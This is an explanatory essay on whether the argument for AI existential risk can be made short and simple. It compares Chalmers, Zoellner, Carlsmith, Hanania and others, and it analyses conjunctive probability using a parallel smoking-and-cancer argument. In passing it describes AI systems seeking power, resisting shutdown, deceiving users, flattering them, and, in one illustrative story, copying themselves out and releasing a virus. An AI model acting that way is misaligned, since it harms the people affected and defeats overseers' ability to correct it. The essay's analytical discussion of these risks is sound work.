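# Must the case for AI existential risk fit into a short, simple argument?

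## The case for AI existential risk and the request for a short version

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A large enough asteroid could cause the first, and a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an example of the second. Some scientists, including the machine-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, think that advanced artificial intelligence poses such a risk. Many of their colleagues disagree. Doubters, and also philosophers who are fairly sympathetic, often complain that nobody has put the case into a few sentences, or into a few premises and a conclusion, so that an outsider could check it. A common reply is that the case rests on too many separate pieces of evidence to fit that form.

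Three terms recur in the dispute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend or would not endorse. It can be quite mild, as when a company trains a chatbot to be helpful and the chatbot learns to flatter its users instead.

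The usual case is that AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, and sooner or later they will probably succeed. Such systems will pursue goals without waiting for instructions at every step, because that makes them more useful. Developers repeatedly adjust a system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals in by hand, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour while people are watching. So the system may well end up with a goal that nobody chose. Whatever that goal is, money, computing power and influence will help the system achieve it, and being switched off would get in the way. A system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to take control away from people, and a superintelligence would be able to do it. AI systems would then determine the future, and humans might be powerless or extinct.

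*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a version of this case in only a few lines. The same group wrote a fuller, step-by-step version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, to have something definite to attack. A short version therefore exists, so the critics must want something different or something more.

People who request "the argument" nearly always mean the argument from misalignment, and even a perfect version of it would not address Michael Nielsen's main worry. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger does not depend on misalignment, because a superintelligence that did exactly what its user asked would still give that user enormous power. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and gets it. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan,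 had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and police raids found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. Nielsen believes that many people find a rogue AI implausible and mistakenly dismiss the whole risk as a result.

### Premises and a conclusion

The best-known request came from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had already done this sort of work on a neighbouring topic. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine better than any human at all intellectual activities would thus be better at designing machines, its successors would be better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's passage into an argument with three premises:

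1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is that, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters. Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater,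 because the conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it.

Chalmers states his premises explicitly, even on so speculative a subject, so that opponents can see exactly what they have to deny and everyone can examine what denying it would imply. He supports the first premise, for instance, with a smaller argument of the same form. The brain is a machine; people will be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour; and such an emulation would be AI. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to say that the brain is more than a machine, that nobody will ever manage to emulate one, or that the emulation would not be intelligent. Chalmers names philosophers and scientists who have held each of these positions and replies to them. He also acknowledges that the whole argument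 assumes intelligence is a single thing that one can measure and compare across systems.

The three premises would fit on an index card. The article is 59 pages long, but much of it deals with other matters, such as whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. Someone who accepted all three premises would still need a second argument to get from superintelligence to disaster. Chalmers mentions an end to the human race among the possible dangers of an intelligence explosion and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, but the premises give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

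In 2023 Chalmers looked for that second argument by asking publicly whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) quotes his question. It led to an exchange on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the most prominent person to hold that AI will kill everyone unless the world changes course.

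According to Erhardt (2023), in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*, Chalmers and Yudkowsky partly talked past each other. Chalmers asked several times how the pieces fitted together, and Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of relevant considerations. Chalmers replied that he saw many of those "but no clear central chain of reasoning", and after some back and forth he proposed a formulation himself. Erhardt thinks Yudkowsky never offered what Chalmers wanted, an argument in the style that analytic philosophers like. That seems right, but it leaves open whether Yudkowsky had such an argument and did not bother to write it out, or whether his reasons for expecting ruin do not form a chain at all. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, takes the second view and admits he knows of no single canonical source. He and Erhardt each wrote out a set of premises anyway.

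According to Bensinger, Chalmers followed up by asking for canonical cases for the individual premises, meaning the arguments that support each one. A full answer would have been a long document, so he was not asking for fewer words.

Other people wanted much the same thing, often because they wanted to disagree with it. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Matthew Barnett (2023) put his question to effective altruists ("EA" in the title), whose movement devotes a good deal of attention to the risk. He disagreed with the standard argument at many points and could not tell which of them his opponents thought important. So he asked for the best single article, or set of articles, making a well-reasoned and comprehensive case that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. The word "comprehensive" suggests that he did not want a two-sentence argument.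 He had thought of replying to a detailed report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but worried that it did not represent the people who rated the danger high.

In 2024 a philosopher who argues that AI poses an existential risk made the complaint in an academic journal. Most discussion of the risk, the philosopher wrote, appears in blog posts, internet forums and think-tank reports. Some of it is insightful, but little is explicit or rigorous enough to convince a critical reader, and critics have no canonical, detailed exposition to respond to. They also have little professional reason to respond, since academia does not reward careful objections to a forum post. The predictable result is poor criticism. As a remedy, the philosopher offered a deductively valid argument (one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are) and defended each premise separately, so that a reader who disagreed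 could say which premise was false and why. Making the case more rigorous in this way usually makes it longer.

The complaint has continued even after the publication of a whole book on the subject. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that there is still "no standard argument to respond to". They allow that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, comes closer than anything else to a canonical case, but they object that the book does not lay out its premises cleanly. They count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words of stories about an invented AI company in the chapter with the main argument for misalignment.

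Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they have a stake in the matter, since their own critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. The lack of a standard text is a weaker excuse than they suggest, because a critic can answer several texts at once, as scholars often do. It is more telling that they easily sum up the book's thesis in two sentences. The thesis is that present training methods will produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones, and that once those AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. The critics' own short summary did not satisfy them because it lacked the premises that lead to the thesis and some evidence for those premises.

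### A sentence or two

Logan Zoellner set a stricter standard in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* (2024), posted that October on LessWrong, a forum where many regulars take the risk very seriously. He starts from the premise that most experts think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and he holds that anyone who wants him to depart from their view must give him a "strong good argument". Such an argument must be logically simple, meaning that it can be stated in a sentence or two, and each of its claims must be either self-evidently true or backed by evidence.

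Zoellner wants the first property because he thinks every added detail is another chance to be wrong. To illustrate the second, he says it is self-evident that an AGI, if one exists, will be made of atoms, but not that it will share no human values. In the discussion under the post, he adds that no claim can be self-evident if many people disagree with it. People dispute nearly every important step in the case for AI risk, so by this rule all those steps need evidence.

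Zoellner says the arguments he knows of fail the test, and he sorts them into two groups. He describes the "bad" ones as long lists of claims, most of them without evidence and some plainly false. His main example is Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*, a catalogue of reasons to expect catastrophe. He complains that Yudkowsky makes no attempt to organise the items into a single argument and relies on assumptions he considers contrary to fact, including an analogy with human evolution and a very rapid rise in AI abilities. Zoellner ignores lists like this because he could match a hundred arguments for a conclusion with a hundred against it, and he has no reason to trust that the compiler didn't simply collect whatever supported their side.

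The "weak" arguments are short, but they prove too little. He caricatures them as the claim that AGI will be powerful, powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and AGI could therefore doom everyone. He gives them only slight weight, even taken together. He later adds a third group, for arguments that assume one particular and unlikely path to AGI and then show that it ends badly. He rates these above the lists because they at least follow a logical order.

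An argument with few details is likely to be "weak", and one that supplies the details risks assuming a path to AGI that Zoellner finds improbable, which leaves little room for an argument that would satisfy him. To show that such an argument is possible, he offers one from a different field. Experts agree, he says, that nuclear power costs more than solar power. He thinks they are mistaken, because regulators require nuclear plants to be "as safe as possible", and an industry under that rule can never become cheaper than competitors who are free of it. A reader may reject this and still know what to ask next: how much of the cost comes from regulation, whether any country has built plants for less, and what level of safety would be acceptable.

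Zoellner's nuclear argument opens a useful conversation, but it meets his own standard less clearly. The claim that regulation accounts for the high price is not self-evident. Many people dispute it, and Zoellner cites no evidence for it. He usefully shows where the evidence would go, but the evidence itself (cost breakdowns, comparisons between countries) would take many pages and some expertise to assess. So the argument meets the second condition only if the supporting material may sit outside the two sentences. If it may, an argument about AI should have the same allowance, and its one or two sentences would then be only part of a much longer argument.

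Even people who share the worry and want to be brief far exceed his limit. A MIRI employee wrote the 8,000-word *Deadly by Default* because, he says, he knew of no short, simple, standalone document that lays out the whole case in language a bright high-school student could follow.

People who complain that the case for AI risk has not been properly stated are asking for an explicit structure, for brevity, or for both. Chalmers asked for premises, a conclusion, and a clear view of what supports what, at whatever length that takes. Zoellner asked for brevity as well. An author can supply either without the other. Chalmers's own 2010 article has the structure and runs to 59 pages. Nielsen mentions a common one-sentence summary of the danger, that humans should be as wary of building more capable successors as chimpanzees ought to be of humans, which leaves nearly all of its premises unstated.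 If the case is too complicated for two sentences, saying so may be a fair answer to Zoellner, but Chalmers could still ask for the premises.

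## What "short", "simple" and "self-contained" each require

Zoellner wants a "logically simple" argument, by which he means one that fits into a sentence or two. Other people use "simple" differently. In a LessWrong discussion of how to explain AI risk to outsiders, one commenter asked for explanations that are direct, atomic and plain. A direct explanation has as few steps of reasoning as possible, ideally none. An atomic one does not depend on concepts the listener would have to know already, and a plain one avoids the forum's in-group phrases, even the useful ones. The commenter was thinking of congressional staff with no prior interest in the subject, and considered several concrete examples much simpler than a dense abstract statement, even if they take more words.

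People who ask for a short, simple or self-contained argument may want few words, few premises that the conclusion depends on, few unfamiliar concepts, or an argument they can follow without reading anything else. An argument can have some of these properties without the others. "Instrumental convergence makes misaligned superintelligence lethal" has six words, but it means nothing to someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that things like money and staying switched on help with nearly any goal. *Deadly by Default* is 8,000 words long so that a high-school student can follow it without other reading. "The people who invented this technology fear that it will kill us, and they ought to know" is short and uses no unfamiliar concepts, but a listener who wants to know why those people are afraid has to look elsewhere.

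Cutting words can make an argument harder to understand. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is Yudkowsky) criticises some very short summaries by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young. One of them is so dense that, according to the essay, a newcomer would understand each word but not the whole. The essay's replacement takes smaller steps. It begins with the claim that engineers have mostly understood the systems their technology depends on. In machine learning, by contrast, a computer learns to produce the outputs people want without anyone telling it how. Its makers often have no idea why it behaves as it does, so it could easily do things nobody wanted, and if it is powerful the results could be catastrophic. One reader objected that most people would not know the word "output". Another, a drama teacher who regularly deals with about 100 people, guessed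 that 10 of them would understand the essay's examples in 20 seconds. Insiders seem to misjudge which words are ordinary, and *meta on the simplest case for ai catastrophe* (2026) lists jargon among the common weaknesses of introductions to the subject.

Here is one version of the argument from misalignment, in a single sentence:

> AI companies will build superintelligent systems whose goals nobody can choose, so people will permanently lose control of the future.

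The sentence has 20 words and three premises: companies will build superintelligent systems, the systems will have goals, and nobody can choose those goals. The second premise is easy to miss because only the word "whose" conveys it. The sentence is short, but it doesn't explain "superintelligent", and a newcomer could reasonably ask why a company can't choose its own product's goals.

### Inferential distance

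How much explanation the sentence needs depends on who is listening. LessWrong's *inferential distance* entry defines inferential distance as the number of steps or concepts a listener still needs in order to understand a speaker's point. Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) gives the example of a biologist who defends the theory of evolution by calling it the simplest explanation. A physicist will find this a strong argument, because the history of physics from Newton to Einstein has taught physicists how much a simple explanation is worth. Someone without that training will find it only mildly interesting, because simplicity is not much help with office politics or a broken car. The biologist would first have to explain to that listener what counts as evidence and why some kinds count for more than others, which may take many pages.

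Yudkowsky thinks people explaining an idea usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. A biologist who does this seems arrogant to the listener and decides that non-scientists are idiots. He traces the habit to prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200, without writing, and shared nearly all their background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to explain where it was, but not why water is worth drinking. This evolutionary story is speculative, and he offers no evidence for it. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the story, is to start from something the audience already accepts and supply every step from there.

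García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes trying to follow that advice with British parliamentarians. She works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. By her estimate, 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for basic tasks. When told about the risks, one answered that if a company were developing something unacceptably dangerous, "the board will stop it". That parliamentarian had a reason to reject the example's first premise, that companies will build such systems at all, and a longer explanation of AI goals would not have addressed that reason.

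A follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to do so. Insiders take this for granted, but to someone who doesn't know it, the claim that nobody can choose a system's goals sounds absurd. These are a campaigner's recollections, so they are weak evidence about lawmakers in general, but each identifies a specific step that an insider would have skipped.

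Inferential distance can also be a convenient excuse. When a listener thinks an argument has a gap, the listener may lack some background or the gap may be real, and "you need to read more" is an equally easy reply in both cases. A speaker who blames inferential distance should be able to write down the missing steps.

### Shared premises and the full form of an argument

In a comment on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, RobertM objected to Zoellner's claim that a longer argument is more likely to contain a mistake. RobertM wrote that an argument's length depends largely on how many premises the speaker and listener share, because a new argument about AI risk takes many more sentences to explain to a newcomer than to someone who has spent a lot of time in the field. RobertM added that many details only narrow down which argument the speaker is making, and that the argument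 does not fail if one of them is false.

TAG answered that this is a point about communication, not truth. A conjunctive argument, one that works only if all its premises are true, does not become more probable when the speaker leaves some of them out. What TAG calls the "Platonic" form of an argument contains every premise it needs and nothing else. The argument's probability depends on how many premises that form has and how likely each one is. TAG thinks people speaking in public should stay close to that form because they cannot assume that their audience shares their premises.

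The example moves some way towards its full form when it has five premises:

1. AI companies will build superintelligent systems.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. Nobody will be able to choose those goals.
4. Goals that nobody chose will conflict with what people need.
5. In a conflict with people, superintelligent systems will win.

So people will permanently lose control of the future.

This version has 47 words, counting the conclusion, which depends on all five premises. The 20-word sentence left the last two unstated, but its conclusion depends on them too. Anyone who found that sentence convincing was either assuming them or accepting a conclusion that did not follow.

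Five premises still leave gaps. A chess program pursues the goal of winning, and it will never fight anyone over electricity. So the claim that unchosen goals will conflict with human needs is plausible only for lasting aims that concern the wider world, and the list does not say that the systems will have those. AI Impacts warns of this sort of slip, in which "goal-directed" means one thing in one premise and something else in another. The word "conflict" shifts as well, from incompatible aims to an open struggle, although people with incompatible aims often compromise. When AI Impacts spells out its own last premise, it describes badly motivated systems as "capable of taking control", which leaves open whether they would try. The list also ignores the chance that other AI systems might defend people, or that a victory might be local or temporary. Filling these gaps gives:

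1. AI companies will build superintelligent systems.
2. Those systems will pursue lasting aims for the wider world.
3. Nobody will be able to choose those aims.
4. Lasting aims that nobody chose will conflict with what people need.
5. The systems will fight for their aims rather than compromise.
6. No other AI systems will protect people.
7. In a fight with unprotected people, superintelligent systems will win.
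8. Their victory will be worldwide and permanent.

So people will permanently lose control of the future.

The list now has 78 words and eight premises. TAG is right that the 20-word sentence is no more probable than this list, because the sentence supports its conclusion only if all eight premises are true. RobertM is also right, because a writer could add thousands of words to the list without adding a ninth premise. For example, a chapter on how companies train AI systems would support the claim that nobody can choose those systems' aims. AI Impacts suggests that superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly through either exceptional intelligence or destructive ideas that minds only slightly beyond our own could find. Either would support the claim that the systems would win, so the argument does not need both.

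TAG writes "Correct" under RobertM's point that an argument can survive the failure of some of its details, but also under the claim by Zoellner that RobertM was rejecting. TAG and RobertM disagree more sharply over RobertM's example, a supposedly trivial argument that AI will not have values friendly to humans because nobody knows how to give present-day systems any particular values. RobertM calls it self-evidently true. TAG replies that it skips 99% of the full argument, since nobody has proved that "human values" are coherent or that AIs will be agents driven by values.

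TAG's complaint about agents is fair, and the list above includes a version of that premise. But the list doesn't depend on human values being coherent. It mentions only what people need, and people need food and air whether or not their values are coherent. Writing an argument out in full can therefore remove a disputed premise as well as expose one. TAG also asks for proof, which is a stricter demand than completeness, and few claims about the future can be proved.

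An argument can also be written out in full in more than one way. A writer could combine the premises about fighting and about other AI systems, leaving seven, or split the last premise into "worldwide" and "permanent", making nine. The probability that all the premises are true stays the same either way, so the number of premises means little unless they are about equally demanding.

RobertM argues in the final reply that two sentences could not contain the full form of any non-trivial claim. If that is right, and TAG is right that public arguments should stay close to their full form, then nobody could meet Zoellner's standard in public on any interesting subject.

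### The same exercise with smoking and lung cancer

Hardly anyone now disputes that smoking causes lung cancer, so it makes a good test. A committee advising the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reviewed the evidence in 1964. According to Alberg, Shopland and Cummings (2014), in *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report*, it concluded that cigarette smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men. The argument in one sentence is:

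> Smokers get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, so smoking causes lung cancer.

That is 14 words and one premise, and as it stands it is a bad argument. People who carry cigarette lighters presumably get lung cancer more often too, and the lighters don't cause it. With five premises it improves:

1. Studies find far more lung cancer in smokers than in non-smokers.
2. Faulty methods do not explain the difference.
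3. Chance does not explain the difference.
4. Early cancer does not make people smoke.
5. Nothing else about smokers explains the difference.

So smoking causes lung cancer.

This takes 43 words. The last premise covers two quite different rivals, something in smokers' inherited constitution and something else in their surroundings. The list also assumes that no further explanation remains, and that the result applies to people outside the studies, which is not trivial when the committee's own conclusion covered only men. Written out, the argument becomes:

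1. Studies find far more lung cancer in smokers than in non-smokers.
2. Faulty methods do not explain the difference.
3. Chance does not explain the difference.
4. Early cancer does not make people smoke.
5. Smokers' inherited constitution does not explain the difference.
6. Smokers' other exposures do not explain the difference.
7. If none of these explains the difference, smoking does.
8. What is true of the people studied is true of people in general.

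So smoking causes lung cancer.

The full form of the smoking argument has 74 words and eight necessary premises, about the same as the AI argument. The exact match is a coincidence of how the premises are divided, but the smoking argument can't be reduced to one or two premises without packing several claims into each, so RobertM's reply holds up on this point.

The two arguments differ much more in the evidence for their premises. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the evidence available in 1964. In 25 case-control studies, researchers compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people without the disease. Taken together, the studies found that the odds of being a smoker were 5.43 times as high among the patients. All but two found a statistically significant link, which makes chance a poor explanation. In seven cohort studies, which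 followed groups of people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

The committee also had to judge methods. It dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among smokers. Both studies compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had no record of which individuals smoked.

Ruling out rival explanations took separate work. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that some people are constitutionally inclined both to smoke and to get lung cancer. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, researchers rejected this in the 1950s mainly because lung cancer had increased within a few decades, much too fast for a change in people's inherited constitution to explain. A study of identical twins, only one of whom smoked in each pair, supported the same conclusion,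 but not until 1996.

*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* recounts that people had also attributed the rise in lung cancer to better diagnosis or to car exhaust, which men breathed more than women did. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes a general reply to such suggestions, that any hidden cause would have to be at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as cigarettes are, and that nobody had found one. According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, other researchers produced cancer in rabbits and mice by painting tar from cigarette smoke on the animals' skin, and found cancer-causing chemicals in the smoke. These findings made the case longer and stronger without adding a premise that it needed.

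Nobody has evidence of this quality that superintelligent systems would refuse to compromise or that no other AI would protect people, and nobody can run a cohort study to get it. Doubters have good reason to question those premises, which would be just as poorly supported if the argument were half as long.

### Which of the four could bear on truth

The probability of an argument's conclusion depends directly only on how likely its essential premises are to all be true together. The number of premises affects that likelihood but does not determine it. The number of words, the number of unfamiliar concepts and the need for outside reading affect how easily the argument can be communicated. For example, the theory of evolution is equally probable whether a biologist is explaining it to a physicist or to someone else.

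These three properties can still affect what a particular reader has reason to believe. Unfamiliar terms make it harder to notice when a word changes meaning partway through an argument, as "goals" and "conflict" did above. If an argument depends on outside reading, readers who haven't done it must trust those who have. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a cohort study, but they are right to believe it because the people who have read the studies agree. Experts on AI disagree about the risk, so outsiders can't rely on expert agreement and have more reason to ask for premises and evidence they can check themselves.

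## Whether a longer argument is less likely to be right

Zoellner wants arguments to be short because he thinks every added detail is another chance to be wrong. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* he makes an exception for pure mathematics, but elsewhere he thinks an argument with several "therefore"s in a row rarely holds up. With its premises written out, his reasoning seems to be:

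1. A conclusion depends on every step of the argument for it.
2. Outside mathematics no step is certain, so each added step lowers the chance that all of them are true.
3. After enough steps, that chance is small.
4. The conclusion is no more probable than the steps are all together.

So the conclusion of a long argument is probably false.

"Long" here has to mean having many necessary premises, not many words.

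The second premise comes from standard probability theory. Write P(A) for the probability of A, and P(B|A) for the probability of B supposing that A is true. Then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Each further step multiplies the total by the probability of that step given all the earlier ones. No probability is greater than 1, so the total can fall or stay level as steps accumulate, but it can't rise. This table gives the chance that every step is true, if each has the same probability given the ones before it:

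| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If an argument has ten steps, each with a 0.9 probability of being true, at least one step is probably false. But all the steps are more likely to be true in an argument with twenty steps at 0.99 each than in one with five steps at 0.9 each. The full arguments about smoking and AI each have eight premises. The probability that all eight are true is 0.92 if each has a probability of 0.99, and 0.10 if each has a probability of 0.75.

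### The appeal of detail

People are bad at noticing that adding details to a claim makes it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

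Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. So the psychologists tried a version that ruled out this reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still made the mistake.

Forecasters made the same error. At a conference on forecasting in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The less probable event seemed more than three times as likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

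This is a good reason to be careful with vivid stories about AI. A story in which an AI copies itself to a rented server, bribes a laboratory worker and releases a virus may seem more believable than the bare statement that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it is necessarily less probable. A sceptic who finds the story far-fetched also can't conclude from this that a catastrophe is just as far-fetched, because the bare outcome is at least as probable as any one story about it.

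The experiments also don't show that giving reasons for a claim makes it less probable. Participants compared two claims, one of which contained the other, whereas the premises of an argument support its conclusion and are usually not part of it. For example, citing a cohort study doesn't make "smoking causes lung cancer" less probable.

### Hanania's objections

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the writer Richard Hanania says he had always found the arguments that AI will destroy humanity somewhat compelling, yet felt that they were wrong. He uses the multiplication rule to explain why. Sceptics need only one correct objection for the whole case to fail. Suppose there are ten objections, each with only a 20% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are false is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that the case for doom fails.

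He then lists eight objections that don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities that he says he made up:

| Objection | Hanania's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns | 25% |
| 2. Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial | 30% |
| 3. AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| 4. AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| 5. AI will find it useful to negotiate with people | 10% |
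| 6. AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| 7. AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| 8. People misunderstand what intelligence is | 35% |

Multiplying the chances that each one is false gives about a 12% chance of doom. Hanania then reduces this to 4% by allowing a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the disaster and a 40% chance that politics would block a solution. The 4% is therefore his probability of a disaster that people could still avert, and he thinks it is high enough that some people should work on the problem.

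The 12% is correct only if the objections are independent, meaning that whether one is true has no bearing on how likely the others are. Hanania admits that they overlap. He suspects that the third is just part of the second, and he calls the first and the eighth conceptually close. If we drop the first and the third as near-repetitions, the chance of doom rises from 12% to about 22%.

The objections could overlap much more than that. If seven of them could be true only when the eighth was, the chance that all eight are false would be 65%. If they overlapped as little as possible, the chance would be zero, because the eight probabilities add up to 180%, which is enough to cover every possible future. So Hanania's eight guesses allow any probability of doom from 0 to 65%. To narrow that range, he would have to say how the objections are related.

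He expects that his total probability of doom would drop further if he listed all the ways alignment might be solved and gave each its own probability. That is right only if making the list reminds him of possibilities he had overlooked. He gave 30% to the claim that alignment is easy. If he split that claim into three independent ways for alignment to be easy and gave each 15%, the chance that at least one holds would be 39%. His estimate would have risen merely because he wrote a longer list.

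Also, not every objection would be enough on its own to defeat the case for existential risk. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, but the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) point out in *AI Survival Stories* that millions of AIs with only human ability could threaten humanity if people put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. Hanania himself says of the sixth objection that AIs checking one another can create dangers for people as well as opportunities.

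A reader of Hanania's essay replied that the same calculation works in the opposite direction if you count the ways AI might kill us instead of the objections. Any one of those ways would be enough, so ten of them at 20% each would give an 89% chance of doom.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a more careful estimate. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make plans to reach their objectives, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He then gave a probability to each of six premises, always supposing the earlier ones true. By 2070:

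1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity (40%).
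6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Carlsmith warns readers not to rely on the exact figure. His low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be more like 4%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both men used the same six premises, so it doesn't test whether those were the right ones.

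In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. He doubts that this does much to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six and deliberately tried to keep his numbers consistent. Still, the exercise shows that a longer list of premises need not produce a lower overall probability if the person assigning the probabilities is consistent.

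Soares called Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk by 2070 was at least 5%. But he wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this number was "much too low". A reader could agree with him and still keep all six of Carlsmith's premises, since six premises at 90% each give a risk of 53%, and at 95% each they give 74%. Someone who thinks the case for AI risk has too many steps should therefore say which step is less likely than Soares would estimate.

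### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate probabilities in this way tend to get answers that are far too low. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Multiplying six stages at even odds gives about that figure. Trump won the nomination the following year.

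Yudkowsky finds three faults in the usual estimate of this sort. The first, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is multiplying the absolute probabilities of the stages instead of the conditional ones. To judge Trump's chances at a late stage, a forecaster has to imagine that Trump has already got through all the earlier stages, and what everyone would have learned about him from that. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead judged Trump's chances in the spring by what he knew about him in August 2015.

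A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of getting through each of six stages, and a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race, the chance of getting through any one stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because half of candidates are strong and a strong one has a 53% chance of getting through all six. A candidate who has passed five stages is almost certainly strong, so the chance of passing the sixth is nearly 90%, not 50%.

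Something similar could happen with the premises about AI. If it proves very hard to build systems that don't seek power, a system is more likely to do serious damage and people are more likely to fail to stop it. Carlsmith writes that the probability of his fourth premise "goes up a lot" once he supposes the second and third, and he warns that it may be hard to fully imagine the effect of the earlier premises. So he didn't make the error that Yudkowsky puts first, though he might have corrected for it too little.

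Another fault is a reluctance to give any stage a high probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, discusses the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. That is roughly equivalent to an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the party convention. Without the markets, those two numbers might have sounded overconfident. People who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid such numbers, and someone who never goes above, say, 80% can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. The entry adds that the resulting low estimates may be more persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy.

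The remaining fault is to treat the listed stages as the only way in which the event could come about.

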